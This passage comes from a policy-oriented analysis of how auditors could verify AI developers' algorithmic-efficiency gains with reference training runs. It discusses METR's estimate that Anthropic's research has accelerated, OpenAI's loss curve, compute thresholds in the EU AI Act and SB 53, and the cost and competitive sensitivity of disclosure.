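The auditor therefore chooses new seeds and watches the developer repeat the runs from the frozen code. On 64 chips, a run of 2.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP takes under three hours and the baseline run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about eleven, so the developer can repeat both several times.

The auditor has to make sure that training starts from random parameters and not from a partly trained model. The loss at the first step can show this. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss should be close to ln 100,000, or 11.5. If the first recorded loss is 4, somebody has already trained the model. The machines should also have no connection that would let the run fetch hints or data that are not on the list.

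One repeat may not reveal mild seed selection. Suppose the developer tries 20 seeds and presents the lowest loss as the recipe's average, which lowers the figure by 0.019. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01, that is less than two standard deviations of a single run, so one repeat cannot rule out chance. The average of four repeats has a standard error of 0.005, which makes a difference of 0.019 hard to explain by chance. The auditor can then replace the developer's figure with the average of the observed runs, without accusing anyone.

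#### Biases that survive

The audit is better at detecting an inflated figure than a deflated one. A developer that wants its progress to look slow can postpone the experiment that would show a method to be useful, so the auditor will find no successful test in the records. Staff may also avoid writing an idea down until after the report. Interviews might reveal some of this, but a repeat run can only measure methods that have been coded.

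A developer that wants to look fast can still benefit from knowing what kind of text the test will use, such as code, web pages or scientific articles. Even if it has never seen the new text, it can choose its production data to suit that kind, and the comparison with production will then show no difference. Weighting the kinds of text randomly would reduce this advantage but would make successive reports harder to compare.

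An auditor may not be able to tell whether some choices are manipulation. Larsen and colleagues mention a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in masked words, or that changes its tokenizer in strange ways. Each could be a sincere attempt to build a better model, and each could change the loss without a matching change in ability. An auditor can ask for a second measurement with ordinary next-token training, but the measured gain would then exclude a real improvement. The auditor also cannot remove the advantage of a strong teacher model, but can make sure the report mentions it.

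The largest gains may occur at sizes above those the auditor can afford to test. If the draw includes no runs above 10²² FLOP, a method that starts to help at 10²⁴ will affect only the comparison with the production model. That comparison relies on an extrapolated curve, so a developer that wants to hide the method can always attribute the difference to extrapolation error.

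## What the figure says about the pace of progress and about compute thresholds

Once an auditor has confirmed a developer's compute-equivalent gain, readers can use it to estimate how much of the developer's progress came from more compute and how much from better methods. Suppose effective compute rises 12-fold in a year and the developer's largest training run uses 3 times as much raw compute as the previous year's. The efficiency gain is 12 / 3 = 4. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give their shares of the total. Efficiency accounts for ln 4 / ln 12, or 56 percent, and raw compute for the other 44 percent.

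### Reading a series

Two invented years show what the split adds.

| Year | Growth in raw compute | Efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Time in which efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6.0 months |
| 2028 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4.6 months |

The developer's best models would probably improve about as much in the second year as in the first. Readers would need the split between methods and hardware to see that methods were improving faster while hardware growth slowed.

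Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. A developer that used to gain a factor of 4 a year, and now makes two years' progress in one, gains a factor of 4 × 4 = 16. By this measure, the pace in the table rose by a factor of ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.29.

A change of pace is harder to measure than a gain because the middle run's compute is used in both gains, as C_new in the first and C_old in the second, so its error counts twice. If each compute figure has a standard error of 5 percent, the standard error of the ratio of the two gains is about 5 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or 12 percent. The rise from 4 to 6 is a ratio of 1.5, with a 95 percent range from 1.2 to 1.9. That range is entirely above 1, so the acceleration is real. A rise from 4 to 4.5 would have a range from 0.9 to 1.4, and it would take another report to tell whether the pace had changed.

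The series does not show what caused the acceleration. The gain could have risen from 4 to 6 because the developer hired more researchers, gave them better AI tools or more chips for experiments, bought better data, or had one lucky idea.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's published loss curve does not give raw compute, so it cannot show how much of the growth in effective compute came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. Their fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. Converting the faster rate into growth in effective compute requires knowing how much loss falls when compute doubles. If it fell by 0.02 (an invented figure), 0.156 a year would be 7.8 doublings, or a 223-fold increase in effective compute each year.

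| Assumed yearly growth in raw training compute | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

All three rows fit the curve equally well. The total is also uncertain, since a fall of 0.03 per doubling would make it 37-fold instead of 223-fold.

Cotra and colleagues discuss what more data would help readers interpret the curve. The arithmetic requires at least the training compute of each model, which Raschka also asked for, and the slope of the scaling curve for at least one recipe. A reference run would give the efficiency gain directly, and the ladder behind it would give a slope, at least for the sizes tested.

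In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. gw recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before. Solving those problems would have let the company apply the accumulated research and catch up on compute in a few quick steps. There was time for this, since about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the length of a very large run at three to four months. gw isn't certain of the explanation, but thinks that any alternative has to improve on it and that METR should have included it.

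Reference runs every six months could have tested gw's explanation. If gw is right, they would have shown steady gains through 2024 and 2025, say a factor of 2 each time, while the loss of the released models hardly changed. In 2026 the gain would have stayed near 2 and raw compute would have jumped. If OpenAI had instead started to find better methods faster, the gain would have jumped too. The test works only if the reference recipe includes methods that the company has confirmed but not yet put into production. Otherwise two years of stored research would appear in a single report and look like a sudden speedup in research.

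The loss curve may also be a poor guide to the capabilities of finished models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, describes a METR research note of December 5. OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and a second index, MCI, do not. The note suggests that some models make better use of multiple output tokens than others. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without gaining as much from writing a long answer. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. A developer with both a loss target and a benchmark target would at least know whether its gains had accelerated on both.

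### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to much more than a loss curve at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

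The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

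The alternative analyses matter more than the interval, because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of fitting the data. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

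The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that with the public models alone, there is a case for a single step up at Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus, and no other change of pace. Including the recent internal models rules this out and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been both a step up and a faster pace afterward. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. This was an informal exercise done with Claude's help, but it raises a good question about how much of the gain came from raw compute, since a jump that came from training a bigger model would be an effect of that.

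Another objection is about timing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and was still running after METR's report, the commenter nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the industry's speedup of 2024, which Epoch AI found to coincide with the rise of reasoning models, was really a speedup in OpenAI's progress. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor of about 2. Each company sped up once, at different times, so these were not two speedups of the whole industry. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI coding assistants, which were not good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later.

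Measuring Anthropic's gains on two reference targets, a benchmark score and a pretraining loss, would help to answer that. If reinforcement learning arrived late, the benchmark gain would have jumped in late 2025 while the loss gain continued as before. If AI was speeding up research across the company, both gains should have risen. METR saw internal metrics that may well bear on this, but the public can't use them.

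#### From index points to efficiency

The factor of 1.9 describes how much faster the index rose, so it is not an efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues assumed that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If that is right, and Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year (3-fold from raw compute times 4-fold from efficiency), then an index rising 1.9 times as fast implies that effective compute would grow by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, a year. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so raw compute would still grow 3-fold, and efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 112 / 3, or about 37-fold a year.

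On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.6 times the old pace of efficiency gains. The numbers are invented, but whenever total progress accelerates while raw compute grows no faster than before, efficiency gains have to accelerate by a larger factor than the total. A reference run would clearly show a gain as large as 37. If Anthropic's reference gain had only risen from 4 to 6, either the index overstates the acceleration or most of the acceleration came from improvements that the target leaves out.

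### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Its evidence for this estimate includes interviews and internal analyses, many of them redacted, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

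The economist-style reply in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that the guess overlooks research compute, meaning the chips on which staff test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

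Labour here includes work done by AI. Suppose AI multiplies useful labour by K. The company now has more ideas than it can test, so adding chips is worthwhile. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, its best choice is to multiply research compute by K as well. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase and research compute for 45 percent.

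Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, attributes 44 points of METR's 80 percent to AI and 36 to research compute, leaving the other 20 percent unexplained. Applying these shares to a total of 1.9 gives the following factors.

| Source of the acceleration | METR's guess | Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to research labour | 1.67 | 1.33 |
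| Additional research compute | Not separated | 1.26 |
| Other causes | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Product | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The weakest assumption is that the price of chips stays constant. A company that wants more research compute quickly has to outbid others or take compute away from training and paying customers, so each additional chip costs more. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. This share appears to refer to the joint effect of AI and research compute in the model. Since a fifth of the whole acceleration remains unexplained, AI would then account for about 64 percent of it.

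The exponents are also open to challenge. If the exponent were 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI's share would be 72 percent of the total. Tadepalli considers such a split implausible because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and a company that spends sensibly puts more money into the input that contributes more.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had the chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes the cost of serving customers. It does not show how much went to research, or whether research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before, as Tadepalli's argument requires.

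Part of the disagreement is about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had produced more ideas to test, then neither factor would have risen without AI, and it is fair to credit AI with both. Someone considering a cap on research compute needs to know instead how much acceleration would remain without the added compute. In Tadepalli's model, AI would still give a factor of 1.33, or 1.5 with the other causes, instead of 1.9. That is why the post favours rules that restrict research compute. METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent could both be about right, as answers to these two questions.

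#### What a reference run could settle

A reference run could settle whether Anthropic's methods had started to improve faster, by how much, and whether the change came in pretraining, the later stages or both. It would not depend on the index, whose benchmarks are increasingly saturated. It could not settle the dispute over how much AI contributed, because a recipe needs the same compute whether people or AI wrote it and however many experiments went into it.

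To show how much of the gain came from AI's labour and how much from research compute, a developer would have to publish its research compute alongside the gain. As a start, Anthropic's post on the pace of development inside AI companies includes a measure of how it allocates compute, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents. Even with a series of such figures, AI's labour and research compute would probably rise together, and if they always do, their effects can't be separated. The natural remedy is an experiment that gives one team more AI assistance but no additional chips.

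Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds a third possibility, that progress became easier for the same effort. A reader who doubts that AI drove the acceleration has to accept that explanation or show that hiring or experimental compute sped up too. Davidson also thinks the result is evidence against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, that more research labour barely helps unless training compute speeds up too. The result does not test the milder view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

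Whether progress could keep accelerating by itself is a question that needs the efficiency figure directly. In the post on scale-dependent algorithms, Davidson describes the usual way to estimate the decisive quantity:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

In simple models, if r is above 1 once AI does all the research, improvements in AI lead to further improvements fast enough for progress to accelerate even on fixed hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows down. r is the log of the efficiency gain divided by the log of the growth in research inputs. The reference run is used to measure the efficiency gain, so its size can determine whether r is above or below 1. In Davidson's invented example, the gain is 3.3 at the new, larger training budget and 2.5 at the old one. If research inputs tripled over the year, r is ln 3.3 / ln 3, or about 1.1, at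 the new budget and 0.83 at the old one. The value at the old budget is the better guide, because hardware would be roughly constant in the situation the models describe.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have written their thresholds in raw FLOP. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶. As methods improve, a model with the same abilities needs less compute, and after t years at a yearly gain g it needs

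C(t) = C(0) / g^t.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in two years. Nobody knows the real rate well enough to say when a given capability will fall below a given compute threshold. The table uses the illustrative gain of 3 a year, along with Epoch AI's best guess of 10 and its 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

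| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50 | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Whether a legal compute threshold should fall as algorithmic efficiency rises depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall. One meant to cover only the few most advanced models could stay where it is, or even rise, provided those models keep using more compute.

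That last condition may already have failed. In December 2026, Faisal reported McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's spending doesn't help check this claim. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $210 million at $3 per chip-hour. The company spent almost 50 times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so it could easily have trained larger models, but it could also have spent the money on research and serving customers.

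"Most" models need not include the largest, and one outside guess for Mythos was around 10²⁷ FLOP. It also matters whether McCandlish counted reinforcement learning, which SB 53's definition includes, and the compute that teacher models used to write training text. Only the training records could confirm the figure. If it is right under the legal definition, most of one leading company's 2026 models fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, at least partly because its methods are efficient.

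#### The case for effective compute

A threshold in effective compute would account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a recipe is 9 times as efficient as a public baseline recipe from 2024. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP then has an effective compute of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ effective FLOP would cover it. The law would not need an amendment every year or two to keep up with efficiency gains.

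A threshold on effective compute would also remove the incentive to stay just below a raw compute threshold. Under a raw threshold, a company can avoid the obligations by training with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still make its models stronger every year by improving its methods. An effective threshold would count those improvements as well as any added chips.

#### The case against it

The main objection to a threshold in effective compute is practical, because a developer has to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. It can calculate raw FLOP in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, and an inspector can check the result against the chips' logs. Calculating effective compute also requires the gain, which has to be extrapolated at 10²⁶ FLOP. In the earlier example with the steeper curve, runs of up to 10²² FLOP gave a range of 7 to 19 for the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer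 could therefore cross a threshold of 10²⁶ effective FLOP at anywhere from 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP. A company near the threshold would argue for a gain of 7, and a court would have trouble proving it wrong.

An effective threshold would also give every developer a reason to report a low gain, and auditors are worst at detecting that kind of bias. A gain measured on a loss target leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the threshold and still greatly improve its finished models.

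Another objection to a threshold tied to a fixed ability is that, even with perfect measurement, it would eventually cover many small companies and some universities. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now will take about 10²⁴ in four years. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, that training run would cost about $2 million, which they could afford. Supporters can reply that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university trains it. Opponents can answer that the leading companies will by then have much stronger models to defend against it, and that a regulator with limited staff should watch those companies. The two sides disagree about which risks matter, and an efficiency figure can't settle that.

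On balance, the objections are strong enough that raw FLOP should remain the legal unit, with efficiency figures used to revise the threshold. Both laws allow for revision: the AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements, and SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on its definitions from 2027. A regulator with audited reference gains from three developers of, say, 3, 5 and 8 times since the last revision could divide the old threshold by 3 to avoid overcorrecting, or by 8 if it was more worried about missing a model. Before using the 8, it should check that the developer with that gain was not merely catching up. Whichever figure it chose, developers would know the new threshold before they began to train.

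### A company's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Companies also set thresholds for themselves, some of which concern the pace of research rather than the size of a model. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2.

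METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times, just below the early warning threshold of 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". Both are accurate, but they lead readers to opposite conclusions about the threshold. The figure's closeness to 2 helps explain why METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

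On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold.

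A reference series could have informed this decision, but only if the policy specifies which acceleration counts. A total factor of 1.9 is close to the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, the factor is about 1.67 by METR's guess and 1.33 by Tadepalli's split, which are both further from it. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 avoided the problem of attribution by setting the threshold at a one-year increase in effective training compute equal to two years of average progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. If raw compute grew 4-fold in either case, the annual efficiency gain would have to rise from about 9-fold to about 250-fold, and a reference run could show whether it had.

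No measurement would have distinguished a pace of 1.97 times the historical one from a pace of exactly twice. Suppose a developer's reference gain was historically a factor of 4 a year and is now a factor of 15.3, which is 1.97 times the old pace on a log scale. If each gain has a standard error of 7 percent, the 95 percent range for the pace runs from about 1.75 to 2.2 times the old one. A company that waits until the whole range lies above 2 will act late. An early warning threshold should therefore apply as soon as the upper end of the range passes 2, which in this example happens at a central estimate of about 1.8.

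Regular figures would already have been useful in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research on its own. It also found that the staff survey had too small a sample and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but asked for other evidence that would show progress earlier. A reference gain reported every three months would be such evidence, and it does not depend on how much faster employees feel they are working.

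The figure is less useful for the part of Anthropic's threshold that concerns expectations. A company whose last three quarterly gains were 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0 could extend the trend and forecast about 2.5 for the next quarter, but the forecast would miss the effect of a new model that suddenly made researchers much more productive. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it expected the acceleration, and reference runs in 2027 could still show whether it happened.

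## What to disclose, to whom, and at what cost

A leading AI company could easily afford to report its efficiency every three months. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because competitors would read the report too.

### The cost of a measurement

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Karpathy paid about $3 per chip-hour for H100s in January 2026. A company that owns its chips or leases them for years probably pays less, so the table also gives the cost at an assumed $2.

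| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 6,900 | $14,000 | $21,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | $210 million |

A reliable measurement takes many runs. Suppose the current recipe reaches the target with 10²² FLOP and last year's recipe needs four times as much.

| Part of the measurement | Compute (10²² FLOP) |
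|---|---|
| Ladder of four runs, from 0.4 to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP | 6.0 |
| Three more seeds for the two runs nearest the target | 7.2 |
| 20 tuning runs at a tenth of the target's compute | 2.0 |
| One repeat of the baseline run | 4.0 |
| Total | 19.2 |

The total is 133,000 chip-hours, or $270,000 to $400,000, which is 19 times the cost of the single run. The extra seeds account for more than a third of that, and a developer could save some of it by accepting a wider error range.

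A yearly run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs far more. For the steeper recipe in the earlier example, the new run and its baseline together cost $12 million to $18 million. If a past production run serves as the baseline, the developer pays only for the new run, which costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million.

Four quarterly measurements and one full yearly pair would cost roughly $13 million to $19 million a year. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so the programme would cost less than 0.1 percent of a year's spending at that rate. A smaller developer can use smaller runs. If its target takes 10²¹ FLOP, each quarterly measurement costs $27,000 to $40,000.

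Staff time may cost as much as the chips. If three specialists each spend three weeks on a report, at $20,000 per specialist per week, that adds $180,000. The measurement delays other work only briefly. A company with 100,000 chips would give up the equivalent of 80 minutes of its whole fleet each quarter. But if staff are already queuing for chips, the rental price understates the loss, because the company postpones experiments it values more than that price.

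### How often to report, and with which runs

The measurement error limits how often a report is useful. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, it improves by a factor of 1.41 in three months and 1.12 in one month. With a standard error of 7 percent, the 95 percent range is 1.23 to 1.62 for the quarterly gain and 0.98 to 1.29 for the monthly one. Because the monthly range includes 1, readers could not tell from a monthly report whether the methods had improved.

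Yearly reports would be too infrequent to give early warning. If the pace doubled just after one report, readers would not find out for a year. Three months is a reasonable interval for a company at the frontier, and six to twelve months would be enough for one that is well behind it. A company could also make an extra measurement whenever it starts training a major model with a new recipe.

Developers may already do much of this work as part of their research. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes a team at Anthropic called Science of Scaling, led by Ted Moskovitz, which works out how to turn compute into better models, partly to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. A team like that has good reason to train scaling ladders before every large run. Experiments are also getting bigger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier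 AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

Most of these experiments would not serve as reference runs, because researchers usually change one component at a time and the report needs the complete recipe. The ladder that a developer trains just before a production run is the best candidate. The developer must have finished each run's learning-rate schedule and kept the final parameters, but it can test the models on the reference text later. Testing a model of 10 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than ten minutes on one chip.

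If developers can reuse finished runs, one with hundreds of them could submit only those that give the gain it wants. An auditor should therefore see a list of all runs of the recipe and choose from it, and the developer should still repeat one run with a new seed. Under these conditions, reuse would remove most of the cost of the ladder and the tuning.

### What competitors would learn

How sensitive a report is depends on how much it contains.

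| What the developer publishes | What a competitor can learn |
|---|---|
| One gain | How fast the developer's methods are improving |
| One gain and the compute used, for a private text | Little more, because the competitor cannot test its own models on that text |
| One gain and the compute used, for a public text | Which of the two companies is more efficient |
| Gains at several sizes | Whether the new methods work better in large runs, which is a hint about their nature |
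| Losses of all production models | Where the developer stands in pretraining, and when it made its largest advances |
| Parameters and tokens of each run | How the developer divides compute between model size and data |
| The recipe | The methods themselves |

Companies have usually guarded even the fifth item. 机器之心 calls the loss curve one of the most sensitive things a frontier lab has, because it reflects the quality of the lab's data, architecture and algorithms.

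A single ratio can also indirectly reveal how much a developer's raw training compute grew, which companies generally keep secret as well. If outsiders estimate from benchmarks that effective compute grew 12-fold, and the developer reports a 4-fold efficiency gain, they can infer that its raw training compute tripled. However, the estimate from benchmarks is so imprecise that the inferred growth could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

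By the day after McCandlish's statement about the training compute of Claude models, forum commenters were already making such inferences, trying to work out which models he meant. One commenter, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that under the statement the larger Mythos and Fable models could have used more compute than the upper bound he gave, and guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had used less. McCandlish had by then clarified that the bound included reinforcement learning. Outsiders had thus formed a rough picture of individual models from one rounded number about a group.

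#### Whether publication would speed up rivals

Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for the redactions in METR's 2026 assessment. The argument is strong for a recipe. A method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient saves a competitor a third of its compute, worth $46 million to $69 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The method may also be cheap to copy once somebody has described it.

The argument is much weaker for a ratio, which contains no method. A company with a gain of 3 that saw a rival report 8 would still learn that large improvements were available, and might move researchers into pretraining or try to hire the rival's staff. But competitors can already draw similar conclusions from new models and from the companies' own statements. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said publicly that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than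 its peers. A figure that confirmed this would add little to what rivals know.

There is also a safety reason to keep recipes private. backslashN points out that Plan A, a framework for international agreements, assumed developers could safely publish algorithmic progress because someone would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If training a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the amount keeps falling, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to train one. That makes the recipes more dangerous to publish, but it also makes the reported efficiency gain more useful to whoever decides which clusters to monitor.

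Both leading companies have recently accepted some competitive harm to be more transparent. Pachocki wrote that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the concern about helping competitors. McCandlish also acknowledged that disclosure would do some competitive harm, but judged that the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. Each disclosure also supported a policy the company wanted. OpenAI wanted common limits based partly on loss, and Anthropic wanted a lower compute threshold. Neither company has shown that it would publish an embarrassing figure.

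### Effective compute at Anthropic

Anthropic has calculated effective compute for years but has not published a series. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version required comprehensive testing when a model was notably more capable, as indicated by either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

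A company has to estimate its own efficiency gain to apply a rule that requires a test each time effective compute rises fourfold. If raw compute triples and efficiency improves fourfold each year, the company would have to test about every 6.7 months. Under a rule based on raw compute alone, it would test about every 15 months.

In 2025 Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute between models with METR, an outside evaluator. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase, which mattered to Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR recommended that the public version of the report summarise this evidence. The final version said that Anthropic had shared an estimate with METR, but did not give the number.

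METR found Anthropic's redactions reasonable after considering their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial and public interests, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the company. It also said that the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment was the effective-compute estimate and some details about Opus 4.1. Readers therefore knew exactly where they had to trust METR, although they had to trust it on much more in the 2026 assessment.

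Anthropic's policy no longer uses the fourfold rule and now relies on periodic risk reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold Anthropic declared met in November 2026 concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. A doubled pace is harder to measure than a fourfold rise because it requires a record of earlier gains. An effective-compute series that began in 2023 would have supplied that record.

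Zinner also describes an apparent contradiction that an efficiency report should avoid. The day before Anthropic declared the threshold met, it stated in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met it. Both statements can be true, because the documentation concerns a single model while the declaration concerns the company's expected progress. An efficiency report should make clear that it describes the company's methods on a given date, regardless of which models are on sale.

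### What the law requires

None of the three main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report algorithmic efficiency, and only the European one requires a figure for training compute.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include the compute used in training in their technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request. The Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance from 2025, contains a form with fields for the amount of compute and how it was measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the additional duties that apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

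Under Recital 111 of the Act, training compute should include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Heim and Koessler disagreed, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has weakened that argument. If reference runs followed the recital, a developer could use nearly the same compute accounts for them as for the Act.

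California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used. Developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has the same compute threshold and similar duties, and doesn't require developers to publish their training compute either.

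The AI Office could estimate efficiency from the documentation it can already request. If it knew the training compute of several models from one developer and tested their capabilities, it could apply the statistical method that Ho and colleagues used on public models, with exact compute figures instead of outsiders' estimates. The result would still depend on finished models of different sizes, so it would be less precise than a reference run. In California, the yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, which begin in 2027, would be a natural occasion to ask for efficiency figures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices in implementing the law matter well beyond the state, so other governments may follow.

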